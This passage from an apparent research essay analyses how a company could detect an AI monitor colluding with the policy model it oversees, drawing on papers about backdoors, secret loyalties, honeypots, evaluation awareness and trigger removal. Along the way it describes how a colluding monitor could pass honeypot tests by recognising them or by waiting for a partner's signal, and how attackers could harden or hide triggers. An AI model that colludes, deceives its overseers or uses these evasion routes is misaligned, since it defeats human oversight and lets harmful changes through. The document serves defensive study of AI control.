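What it does establish is a ceiling, which follows from standard results in statistics. Let $\alpha$ be the false-alarm rate and $\epsilon$ the relative entropy between innocent and coded behaviour, a measure of how far apart the two are. Then the share of collusion that any such detector catches is at most

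$$\alpha+\sqrt{\epsilon/2}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.005 and the company accepts 1% false alarms, a detector of this kind can catch at most 6% of cases, or 3.5% if it sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages.

Some collusion needs no hidden code. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that coordinated through statements that were all true and individually harmless, which made detectors for hidden codes useless. Neither noise nor rewording would help there, since the signal is in the content. The survey also reports that detectors reading the agents' internal activity separated colluding agents from others perfectly on familiar schemes but did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

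Ghanem's ceiling assumes a monitor that only reads the traffic, but Ghanem suggests that a monitor that disturbs it might do better, and leaves this to future work. The earlier example gives a rough idea of why. Suppose each choice carrying the signal adds 0.005 to $\epsilon$. With ten choices, the ceiling on the detection rate is about 17% at 1% false alarms. If noise forces the models to use 90 choices, the ceiling rises to about 48%. The signal would still get through, and a real detector might fall well short of the ceiling, but the noise would have given it more to detect.

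## Do honeypot tests expose a monitor that is colluding?

The payroll company can test the monitor itself instead of interfering with the signal. In a honeypot test, the company mixes a change that its engineers know is bad into ordinary work and checks whether the monitor flags it. This works well against some colluding monitors. The ones that Rivera and colleagues trained covered for whole kinds of misbehaviour, so two or three suitable honeypots would probably expose them.

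Honest monitors also miss some bad changes, so a monitor that approves one isn't necessarily colluding. The company should therefore test with bad changes that ordinary monitors flag almost every time.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence of honesty. A backdoored monitor passes because the honeypot lacks the trigger. The attacker trained the monitor so that $M(y)=\text{flag}$ without the trigger, and an ordinary honeypot checks only that. A monitor that colludes spontaneously might also pass because it detects the test and behaves well until it is over, or because it treats the change as real but doesn't risk colluding without a signal from its partner.

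### Guessing the trigger

The company could add possible triggers to its honeypots and hope to hit the right one. If each test has a chance $q$ of containing the trigger, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tests contains it is

$$1-(1-q)^n,$$

since $(1-q)^n$ is the chance that they all miss.

Suppose the attacker drew a 40-bit trigger at random from $2^{40}$ (about 1.1 trillion) equally likely options. A million tests would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, and the company would need about 760 billion tests for an even chance. Even if the company put 1,000 candidates in each honeypot, a million tests would find the trigger less than 0.1% of the time. By contrast, a signal that both models chose because it stood out might take only a few guesses to find.

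A honeypot test is more likely to expose a colluding monitor if the backdoor also responds to text that resembles its trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) put three known kinds of backdoor into two chat models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. They measured how many of 50 harmful requests each trigger got a model to answer, then did the same with ten shorter pieces of each trigger. The full triggers worked on 38–70% of the requests and the pieces on 6–70%. In the Llama model, every piece worked on at least 30%.

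Li, Han and colleagues tested only fragments of the original trigger, so their conclusion that its exact form hardly matters is too strong. Their results don't show that unrelated words would work. Their comparison also omits requests with no trigger at all. The Llama model answered 42% of the requests when the trigger was a fragment of only two letters, so it is hard to rule out that the training simply made the model more willing to answer anything.

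Even so, a loose trigger could help the company a lot. If half of the 40-bit trigger were enough, $q$ would rise to $2^{-20}$, and a million tests would have a 61% chance of success. If that half worked only 40% of the time, the chance would be 32%. But the attacker could easily counter this by doubling the trigger to 80 bits, which would make half of it as hard to guess as the original 40.

The attacker also has a reason to make the backdoor precise, since a monitor that approves other people's bad changes will attract attention. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger trained one model with a fixed phrase as its trigger. At first, the model gave the attacker's response to 21% of inputs without the phrase, but more training reduced this to 1%. A monitor that wrongly approved 1% of honeypots would look much like an honest one that missed 1% of them.

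### Auditing a model for a narrow loyalty

Lamerton and Roger also ran the most direct test of whether an auditor can find a hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it. Their audits were black-box, meaning the auditor could only give the model inputs and read its outputs. They tested three versions of their model that encourages one politician's extreme supporters to act, built on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

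The training data contained about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the model encouraged the user. In others, the user wasn't extreme or the politician was the wrong one, and the model refused. These counterexamples made the loyalty much more selective. A 7B model trained without them wrongly showed the loyalty in 22% of conversations where the user wasn't extreme in the right way, compared with 1.5% for the 7B model trained with them. On new conversations that did meet the condition, all three main models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time.

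The researchers used five methods with prepared prompts. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, wrote the first words of its reply, or wrote the start of what looked like its private notes. They also removed the chat format so that the model would continue a text, and let the model write both sides of a conversation. Each method had ten prompts, each run three times, giving 150 answers per model for each level of knowledge. The table shows how many of those answers revealed the loyalty.

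| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers revealing the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Also what activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Whom the loyalty serves, but not what activates it | 3.3–6.0% |
| 5 | Both | 4.7–16.7% |

At level 4, direct questioning of the 7B model worked best, revealing the loyalty in 17% of answers. Knowing what activated the loyalty helped only if the auditor also knew whom it served.

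The researchers then audited each model 20 times at each level with Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. Petri found nothing at the first three levels. At level 5, people reading the transcripts saw the loyal behaviour in 40–50% of them. But they also saw it in 70% of transcripts from the untampered 1.5B model, so the smallest model's result means very little.

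The audits at level 4 did better than the low percentages suggest, because an auditor needs only one revealing answer and each of the three models gave between five and nine. But revealing answers are hard to recognise, because models under pressure often invent hidden loyalties. An AI judge told exactly what to look for was right about only 71 of the 106 answers it flagged. The researchers ruled out the other 35 by comparing them with the loyalty they had trained, which a real auditor couldn't do.

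Diluting the poisoned training data further also made the loyalty harder to find. Three more 7B models learned it from data in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the examples were poisoned. They still showed the loyalty in 56–65% of suitable conversations, but at level 4 they gave at most one revealing answer in 150.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of the three mixtures and rated how concerning they were, from 1 to 5. At the highest poison fraction, five of the seven conversations it rated 5 were poisoned. At the middle fraction, three of five were, and at the lowest, one of three. Random samples of 100 would contain about 12, six and three poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to half of them or fewer. It also gave that rating to two harmless conversations in each sample. At that rate, it would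 raise roughly 20,000 false alarms in a dataset of a million conversations.

Still, a developer needs to find only one poisoned example to start an investigation. These poisoned examples were unusually easy to recognise because they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. An example that teaches a monitor to approve a subtly flawed payroll change would be much harder to notice.

Some researchers are more optimistic about such audits. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that secret loyalties could be hard to detect, but recommend that AI projects audit for them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that the search is manageable because few people or organisations are plausible principals, and defenders have to catch a loyalty to each one only once. The level 4 results give this some support. Trying 100 possible principals with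 150 prompts each would take only 15,000 prompts, which is cheap, although someone would have to sort real revelations from invented ones.

That argument doesn't apply to a randomly chosen signal. The company could guess correctly which intelligence service had tampered with its monitor and still know nothing about the signal. A monitor with a simple backdoor may have no principal to name and may be unable to describe its own trigger. The company is then close to level 2, where it knows such tampering is possible but has no details, and where every audit failed.

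### Recognising the test

A monitor that schemes on its own can instead pass honeypot tests through evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. It can then flag the honeypots and let real attacks through.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best within its family. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

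The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they think about it unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. In its review of earlier work, *EvalDetectBench* mentions that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the course of its training. A model can notice a test without mentioning it, so these figures are only a lower bound on how often it notices.

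Suppose a cautious monitor distinguishes honeypots from real work with an AUROC of 0.89, and its scores for the two follow bell curves of equal width. To recognise 99% of honeypots, it would have to mistake about 72% of real work for tests. It would behave honestly on that work, so only about 28% of its partner's attacks would have a chance of getting through. At an AUROC of 0.76, only about 9% would. Honeypots can therefore reduce the harm from a scheming monitor even if they never catch it.

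Honeypot tests might also catch a colluding monitor eventually. If the monitor recognises 99% of honeypots and approves the rest, then $q=0.01$, and 100 tests have a 63% chance of exposing it. This assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent, which they may not be if the company makes all its honeypots in the same way.

It also assumes that the monitor doesn't wait for a signal, but frequent honeypots give it a good reason to. If one change in 1,000 is a honeypot and one in 10,000 is a real attack, about ten out of eleven bad changes are tests. A monitor that sees a signal can infer that the change probably came from its partner. The company can respond by putting likely signals on its honeypots, like the decoys on known-bad items. If it uses the policy model's favourite signal, and there is a 40% chance each time that the monitor is looking for that one, $q$ falls to 0.004 and 100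 tests succeed about 33% of the time.

The AUROC in these calculations comes from a different task. The models in *EvalDetectBench* had to distinguish standard tests from ordinary work, whereas a monitor has to tell a planted bad change from a real one. A honeypot made from the company's own code may be harder to recognise than a typical benchmark question.

How the company writes its honeypots also matters. *EvalDetectBench* found that all the models it compared judged conversations written by Claude more likely to be real than those written by GPT or Gemini models, mainly because of their style. The difference remained even when another model rewrote the last nine messages of a conversation. The payroll company should therefore have an engineer add a flaw to changes its policy model wrote, instead of asking another model to write the whole honeypot.

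None of this affects a simple backdoored monitor, which passes without recognising anything.

### Borrowing the live signal

The company can avoid the 40-bit search by using the signal that the policy model is already sending. As in BEAT, the chatbot test from Yi and colleagues, it joins a known-bad change $b$ to the live change $x$ and sees whether the monitor still objects to $b$. The quantity to measure is

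$$\Delta(x)=\Pr[M(b)=\text{flag}]-\Pr[M(b+x)=\text{flag}].$$

An ordinary change should leave $\Delta$ near zero, while one that contains the trigger may make it large.

Several of BEAT's design choices would also apply to a monitor. Yi and colleagues chose the harmful request that drew the most consistent replies from the chatbot, because if the chatbot refuses a request only some of the time, its refusal rate has less room to fall. For one trigger, this choice raised the AUROC from 98.5% to 99.8%. Using five harmful requests instead of one raised it to 100% for all three triggers in that comparison. Looking beyond about the first ten words of each reply made detection worse, because the reasons for refusing varied. A payroll company should therefore compare the monitor's verdicts and give less weight to its explanations.

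BEAT also takes fairly little compute. The company can store the model's replies to $b$ alone and reuse them, so each new message needs only the combined test. False alarms would be a bigger burden. If one change in 100 is an attack, the 5% false-alarm rate from the chatbot tests would give about five false alarms for every attack caught. If one change in 10,000 is an attack, it would give about 500.

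BEAT also caught some signals that nobody had trained into the model. It detected jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that get a chatbot to break its safety rules, with an average AUROC above 96%. Yi and colleagues treat jailbreaks as natural backdoors. The test might therefore also detect a spontaneous signal that made the monitor less vigilant in the same general way. But a monitor that colludes by reasoning might find the combined item odd enough to suspect a test.

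An engineer could make the combination less obvious by putting the known flaw in the same file as the live change. This would also help catch a backdoor that suppresses complaints only about the code around the signal.

### Testing the two models together

Testing each model separately can miss a planted signal. The policy model's signal looks like a harmless habit, and the monitor flags every honeypot. The collusion appears only when the monitor reads the policy model's output.

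Research on distributed backdoors makes a similar point about a different attack. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, studied malicious code that an attacker splits into pieces and spreads across several AI agents. Each piece looks harmless, and the attack exists only after another agent puts them together. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between innocent pieces and attack pieces, a measure from 0 to 1 of how different they look. Hu and Wang prove that for any detector that sees one piece at a time,

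$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}\le\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the company accepts a 1% false alarm rate, no such detector can catch more than 3% of the pieces, and a stronger model in the same position wouldn't raise that limit.

Showing a detector more text didn't solve the problem either. In one test, a detector that read all the pieces but didn't know how the attacker had encoded them blocked none of 50 attacks. A language model asked to guess the hidden code blocked six. A detector that received the encoding method and could read the assembled code blocked all 50. Likewise, a reader who doesn't know the signal might learn nothing from comparing the payroll models' transcripts.

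The evidence for watching a whole run is mixed. Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used poisoned tools to pass encrypted fragments to agents. A detector that followed the run flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, usually with at least a dozen steps left, and raised false alarms on about 1% of runs without fragments. But a detector that saw only the latest step caught just as many, because long strings of encrypted text are easy to notice. Seeing the earlier steps helped only after the researchers hid the length of the text. A planted collusion signal might not be as easy to notice as long encrypted text.

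Both studies concern split-up code or poisoned tools, so they offer support only by analogy for testing a policy model together with its monitor. Testing the pair does have one advantage, because the company can observe what happens without decoding anything. It gives the policy model a realistic task, lets the monitor review the result, and has engineers check whether a bad change got through.

Let $a$ be the chance that the policy model attacks and sends its signal during such a test, and $c$ the chance that the monitor then approves. Each test exposes the pair with probability

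$$q=ac,$$

provided that the engineers spot the flaw. For a well-trained planted signal, $c$ is close to 1. If the policy model attacks in just 1% of tests, 300 tests produce at least one approved attack about 95% of the time. The length of the signal no longer matters. For the earlier pair that agreed on a signal 28% of the time, the same number of tests would succeed about 57% of the time, though that pair would also get fewer attacks through in real work.

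The weak point is $a$, because a policy model that recognises the test may do honest work instead of attacking. A model with its own backdoor may attack only when it sees a second trigger, such as a particular client's name. If that trigger is also random and 40 bits long, the company again has only a one-in-a-million chance.

Instead of trying to provoke an attack, the company can check real work. Suppose that one approved change in 1,000 is an attack, and that an engineer who reviews it carefully has a 50% chance of noticing. Reviewing 3,000 randomly chosen approved changes would then have about a 78% chance of uncovering at least one attack. This is expensive, and some money may already be missing by the time an attack is found.

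A monitor that approved a bad change may have missed the problem without colluding. To find out, engineers can give the same change to an unrelated monitor, then remove harmless details from the change one at a time and rerun the original monitor after each removal. If the original monitor flags the change once a particular detail is gone, that detail is probably the signal, and the company can search for it in everything else the policy model has written.

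## Can an implant be found or removed without knowing the trigger?

A honeypot test checks only the monitor's verdicts. If the payroll company has the monitor's weights, it can also study the monitor's internal activity, compare the monitor with another model, or train it further. None of this requires guessing the trigger, but cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would go undetected even under the most thorough inspection.

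### Backdoors that inspection can't find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The classifier works well, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classification of any input by altering the input slightly.

In one version, the customer can run the classifier but can't look inside it. The backdoor changes the classifier's verdict when an input carries a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. To find such an input by testing, the customer would have to forge a signature. But according to TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022), an engineer who examined the classifier's architecture would notice the machinery that checks signatures.

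In the other version, no efficient test can tell the tampered classifier from a clean one, even with a full description of the weights and architecture.

Both proofs assume that the customer has limited computing power and that certain cryptographic problems are hard. The second also covers only classifiers trained in particular, fairly simple ways, so it doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model. It still means that no efficient scanner can work on every kind of model.

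If a planted signal included a signature, nobody else could forge it, which is the protection Simmons's prisoners wanted. But the policy model would have to compute a valid signature for each bad change. A language model probably can't do that reliably without a tool, and the company could log its tool use.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender doesn't have to certify a model in advance, only to judge whether one particular input is setting off a backdoor. They define the task as a game:

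1. The attacker chooses an honest function $f$, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution $\mathcal D$ of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a tampered function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs:
$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[f^*(x)\ne f(x)]\le\varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*).$$
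4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with an ordinary random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and examples of its answers, and has to say which pair it is.

In the payroll example, $f$ is an honest monitor, $f^*$ is the tampered one, and $x^*$ is a bad change with the signal in it.

The attacker must not know the trigger $x^*$ when choosing $f$. Otherwise, the attacker could choose a function that already gives an odd answer at $x^*$, then tamper with it by moving that odd answer to another input. With or without the tampering, the defender would see a function with one odd answer and an input that almost certainly doesn't produce it, and could only guess whether the function had been tampered with.

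The defender's success depends on $\varepsilon$ and on how flexible the attacker's options are. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of functions the attacker can choose from. Its VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the set can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, if a set of monitors has a VC dimension of 3, there are three changes on which they can give all eight combinations of "approve" and "flag", but no four on which they can give all 16.

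With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor" when the VC dimension is large. The $\tfrac12$ is there because the defender can always toss a coin.

The proof that the defender can do this well uses a vote. The defender collects a random sample of ordinary inputs with the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer for the input being checked. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function. This works because a small sample will usually miss the few inputs on which $f^*$ differs from $f$, so the defender usually learns the honest behaviour. The sample must still be large enough to learn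 from, and in the proof it contains about $m=1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs.

Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. Each sample then has about 200,000 inputs and at most a 20% chance of including one the attacker changed. The learned function is wrong on at most $1{,}000/200{,}000=0.5\%$ of ordinary inputs. With enough votes, the defender loses the game at most about $3\,\mathrm{VC}/m=1.5\%$ of the time.

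If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, each sample can have only about 200 inputs, far too few to learn from when the VC dimension is 1,000. The product $\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon$ has risen from 0.001 to 1, and the proof no longer guarantees that voting does better than a coin toss.

So a rarer trigger is harder to find by searching but easier to detect in use. A backdoor triggered by the earlier 40-bit signal would affect at most about one in a trillion ordinary inputs. The same formula gives a failure rate of about 1.4% for that backdoor, even with a VC dimension of a billion.

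In Goldwasser and colleagues' setting, the customer has to find a signed input without the key. The defender in this game is given the input by the attacker and only has to judge whether the function's output fits its behaviour on other inputs. A payroll company that checks each change as it arrives is in the defender's position.

### What obfuscation takes away

The general voting method takes exponential time, so no company could run it on a real model. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists whenever the functions in $\mathcal F$ can be learned quickly. They also show that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, which are roughly all programs whose size grows manageably with the length of their input. These include practical neural networks.

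This result assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be obfuscated so well that no efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two programs that behave identically. The attacker starts with an obfuscated program whose answers look random, changes its answer on the trigger alone, and obfuscates it again. The trigger is as rare as possible, but its rarity no longer helps the defender. Even with both the program and the trigger, the defender can't detect the change, and can't predict the correct answer from the program's other answers because they look random.

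Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of obfuscation, though a trained network could still be very hard to interpret. The theorem means that a defence has to exploit something specific about the model or how it was made. It doesn't mean that backdoors are undetectable in every practical model.

One example is a decision tree, which sorts each input through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives a verdict at the end of a branch. If all inputs are equally likely, a branch that very few of them reach must be long, so the defender can reject any input whose branch is unusually long. This check takes no longer than running the tree once. The researchers call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer.

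Mechanistic defences can fail too. The paper credits Thomas Read with finding a logical formula and a tampered version of it that disagree on only one input. Each component of the tampered formula still receives every combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a defender who checked each component for rare activity would find nothing unusual.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Practical detectors lack that guarantee and look for traces that real backdoors tend to leave. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses two such traces. Backdoored language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on, so a tester can sometimes get a model to repeat them. A trigger also produces distinctive patterns in the model's outputs and attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws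 on. The scanner extracts possible fragments of poisoned data and uses these patterns to reconstruct the trigger.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes its research as groundwork for a practical scanner for models with public weights. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft says the scanner uses three signals and has a low false-positive rate. This approach could help find a planted collusion signal, because the monitor may have memorised a random string that would be nearly impossible to guess.

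Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether one of their own backdoored models would leak in this way. The model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They drew 512 short samples from it without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which wouldn't have triggered the backdoor.

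That result is evidence against relying on memorisation alone, but the researchers didn't run the full scanner, and their trigger was an attitude rather than a fixed string. If the true rate of related samples is one in 512, a tester who drew about 1,500 samples would have a 95% chance of getting at least one, but would still have to recognise it.

When two models collude spontaneously, neither has been trained on poisoned examples that it could leak. The company would learn more by sampling the policy model to find the signals it chooses most often, as in the matching games.

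### Comparing the monitor with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with a public model that the tester believes is clean. The tester trains the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on several thousand ordinary conversations. Those conversations almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden one. The tester then shows both models new prompts and measures how far their activity differs. If $h_l$ is the activity at layer $l$, one of the two scores is

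$$s(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{clean}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right).$$

Each term is zero when the two activity patterns point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

The researchers tried this on eight backdoored models, scoring the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each model. Prompts that resembled the trigger also stood out, so the method can help someone who doesn't know the trigger. For the Voldemort model, a group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts scored about six standard deviations above the average, which could have given an investigator a starting point.

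A random signal has no such neighbours. Two of the tested models dropped their safety rules when given an arbitrary string, and the method couldn't recover either string. It did rank several kinds of harmful request near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. A monitor with a random trigger might similarly stand out on obviously bad code. But the researchers warn that two separately trained models will differ somewhat in how they handle sensitive requests even without tampering.

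Prompts that contained the strings themselves scored about 65 and 95 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. This fits the lesson of Christiano and colleagues' game. The payroll company might never find the signal by testing the monitor beforehand, but it could score every live change and investigate those with extreme scores.

The method depends heavily on which clean model is used. If the company unknowingly chooses the tampered base model its monitor came from, both models may contain the implant and the difference between them could disappear. A model from another family avoids that problem but makes the comparison less clear. In two tests, replacing a Qwen model with a Llama one cut the trigger's score from 8–10 standard deviations to 3–4.

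An attacker who knows about the method can also train the suspect model to resemble the clean one, but this made the Voldemort backdoor less reliable. With a mild penalty for looking different, one version of the attack lowered the Harry Potter group from first to 31st of the 518 groups, and the backdoor fired only 48% of the time. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor fired 13% of the time. A policy model that relied on a monitor with such an unreliable backdoor would soon get caught.

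The tests covered only models of about 7–9 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately placed a few prompt groups close to the triggers. They tested attacker countermeasures on just one backdoor.

The closest test to spontaneous collusion used a model that had learned to cheat the automatic graders of its coding tasks. Prompts that described how a grader worked ranked first. This is encouraging because the comparison doesn't need a fixed trigger or a poisoned example. But the case was easy. Nearly all of the model's later training had involved grading, and an honest model with the same training might also have stood out. The separate team that made the model had also primed it with documents about ways to cheat.

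If a monitor's tendency to collude came from something that most models learn, the clean model could share it. The two models would then agree on the changes where the company needed them to differ. When they do differ, the comparison doesn't show why. For example, Qwen2.5 stood out on politically sensitive topics in China, but the researchers decline to say whether anyone installed that behaviour deliberately.

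### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used these networks to study models with a harmless backdoor that made them continue English text in French or German. They looked for features active on triggered text but not on ordinary translation requests or other text. Then they switched those features off to see whether the backdoor stopped working.

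In the 8-billion-parameter model, every kind of component examined contained near-perfect trigger detectors, but most of them had little control over the behaviour. One feature identified the French trigger without error, yet switching off the selected features at that site didn't reduce the amount of French. The features that did control the behaviour were in the residual stream, the running total of information that each layer reads and adds to. Switching off a selected set of those features cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%. For German, the share fell from 92% to zero.

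So a feature that reacts to a planted signal could be very good for detecting the signal but useless for removing the implant. Detection might be enough for the payroll company, since it only has to send the change to an engineer.

To find that feature, however, the researchers compared triggered text with other text, which the payroll company can't do. They also tried to approximate an audit by someone who didn't know the trigger by keeping it out of the autoencoders' training data. They still found features that made the model write French or German, with success rates above 90%, but concluded that identifying the path from trigger to behaviour required examples of the trigger. The company might therefore find the monitor's general "approve" feature and learn nothing about the signal.

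Spontaneous collusion could leave a different trace than a planted signal. Li and colleagues found that a trigger in their backdoored chat models made the internal activity for harmful requests look much like that for harmless ones. If a tampered monitor works this way, it doesn't register the bad change as bad, so a detector that looks for approval of work the monitor has registered as bad would miss it. A monitor that colludes by reasoning has to register the flaw, or at least its partner's request, before it approves the change. Such a detector might therefore work better on spontaneous collusion than on a planted signal, but nobody in these studies tested that.

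### Training the backdoor away

The company might try to remove a backdoor without finding it. The best-known evidence on this is Sleeper Agents, the 2024 experiments in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models to study two threats. An attacker might poison a model, or a model might become deceptive during ordinary training and behave well until it believed training was over.

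Those backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and then penalise it. As Haselhorst and colleagues note, adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger better. Later in 2024, a team that included some of the same researchers found that linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The team trained the probes on generic pairs of contrasting examples, so the researchers didn't need to know the trigger.

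Detection has since improved slightly. Haselhorst and colleagues ran their comparison on a public reconstruction of one of the sleeper agents. The highest-ranked prompts resembled its trigger, but none of them activated the implant.

Removal has also become more promising, at least with training designed for the purpose. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on Qwen3-8B. A defender who suspects an unknown backdoor trains a second one into the model, using a known trigger, and then trains it away, hoping to remove the first as well.

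In 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor was enough to erase the first about 56% of the time. The researchers classed another 19 cases as rerouted, meaning the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. The original backdoor survived partly in 10 cases and fully in 15. These three groups total 44 cases, but the remaining 44% of experiments would be about 51, so the paper's figures don't quite match. In 35 of 40 detailed runs, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time after the second step.

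The original backdoor never survived the first step intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two locations. A defender who doesn't know the type could try several, but an attacker can also plant several backdoors. When a model had two to four backdoors, installing a new one erased only about 36% of them. If the defender knew one of the original backdoors and trained it away, the others also disappeared in 52 of 60 cases.

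The payroll company might be able to use rerouting against the attacker. It could install its own backdoor that makes the monitor flag any change containing a known harmless signal. If the attacker's signal were rerouted to the same action, the monitor would also flag changes containing that signal. Huang and colleagues didn't test this on a monitor, and their triggers were broad categories like language and location, not random strings.

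The larger difficulty is checking that the removal worked. The researchers could measure what was left because they knew the original triggers, but the company would not know them. Even when the model behaved normally again, traces of the old trigger remained in its middle layers. The model could still recognise the trigger without acting on it, much as Antoun and colleagues' detectors recognised triggers without controlling them. It is not known whether later training could reconnect that recognition to the model's behaviour.

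Retraining a monitor to make it safe could switch on a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning a model was itself the trigger, so a company that retrains its monitor should repeat its other tests afterwards. The merging defence from BadJudge, which averages the monitor's weights with another model's, avoids the extra training but does not remove an implant that both models share.

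The two-step method may have nothing to act on when collusion is spontaneous. Its second backdoor interferes with a trained link between a trigger and an action, and a monitor that reasons its way to approval may have no such link. Training the monitor on honest reviews might make it less willing to collude, but the adversarial training results in Sleeper Agents suggest that it might instead learn to collude more carefully.

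### Is scheming a kind of backdoor?

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly because they see an analogy with deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it sees signs of training and stops when those signs are missing. In their game, $f$ would be a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ the deceptive one, $\mathcal D$ the training inputs, and $x^*$ a rare input on which the model stops cooperating. A monitor that colludes spontaneously fits the same description, because it reviews almost all changes honestly but misbehaves on the few in which it recognises a partner. If the analogy holds, a company that can catch either planted or spontaneous collusion as it happens should have a good chance of catching the other.

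The analogy is weakest in its assumption of a random trigger, as the researchers point out. The defender's guarantee requires $x^*$ to be chosen at random, but a deceptive model is under no such restriction. An attacker who plants a randomly drawn signal comes close to meeting this requirement. Two models that settle on a focal point don't meet it, because their signal depends on what stands out to them.

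This matters for the voting defence, which replaces the suspect monitor with many new ones trained on its ordinary verdicts. A random backdoor would seldom pass to the new monitors. But if the original learned to collude through ordinary training, the replacements might too, and the same signal might stand out to them. They would then all vote to approve outputs that carry it. Christiano and colleagues call learning-based defences unsatisfying because a similar learning process produced the deception.

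They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. If a detector could spot the computation a model uses to infer that it is no longer in training, it should work whether or not an attacker planted that computation. In the payroll monitor, the equivalent would be the step from "this change has an odd feature" to "so I should approve it". No detector described here isolates that step without examples of the signal.

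When a model learns to collude without an attacker's involvement, the defender has the advantage of access to the whole training process. In the obfuscation proof, the attacker wins only by keeping a key secret, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. With spontaneous collusion, nobody is keeping such a secret, and the developer has the training data, the intermediate versions of the model and the record of what training rewarded. The developer could run the detectors on each version to see when the monitor's reviews began to change.
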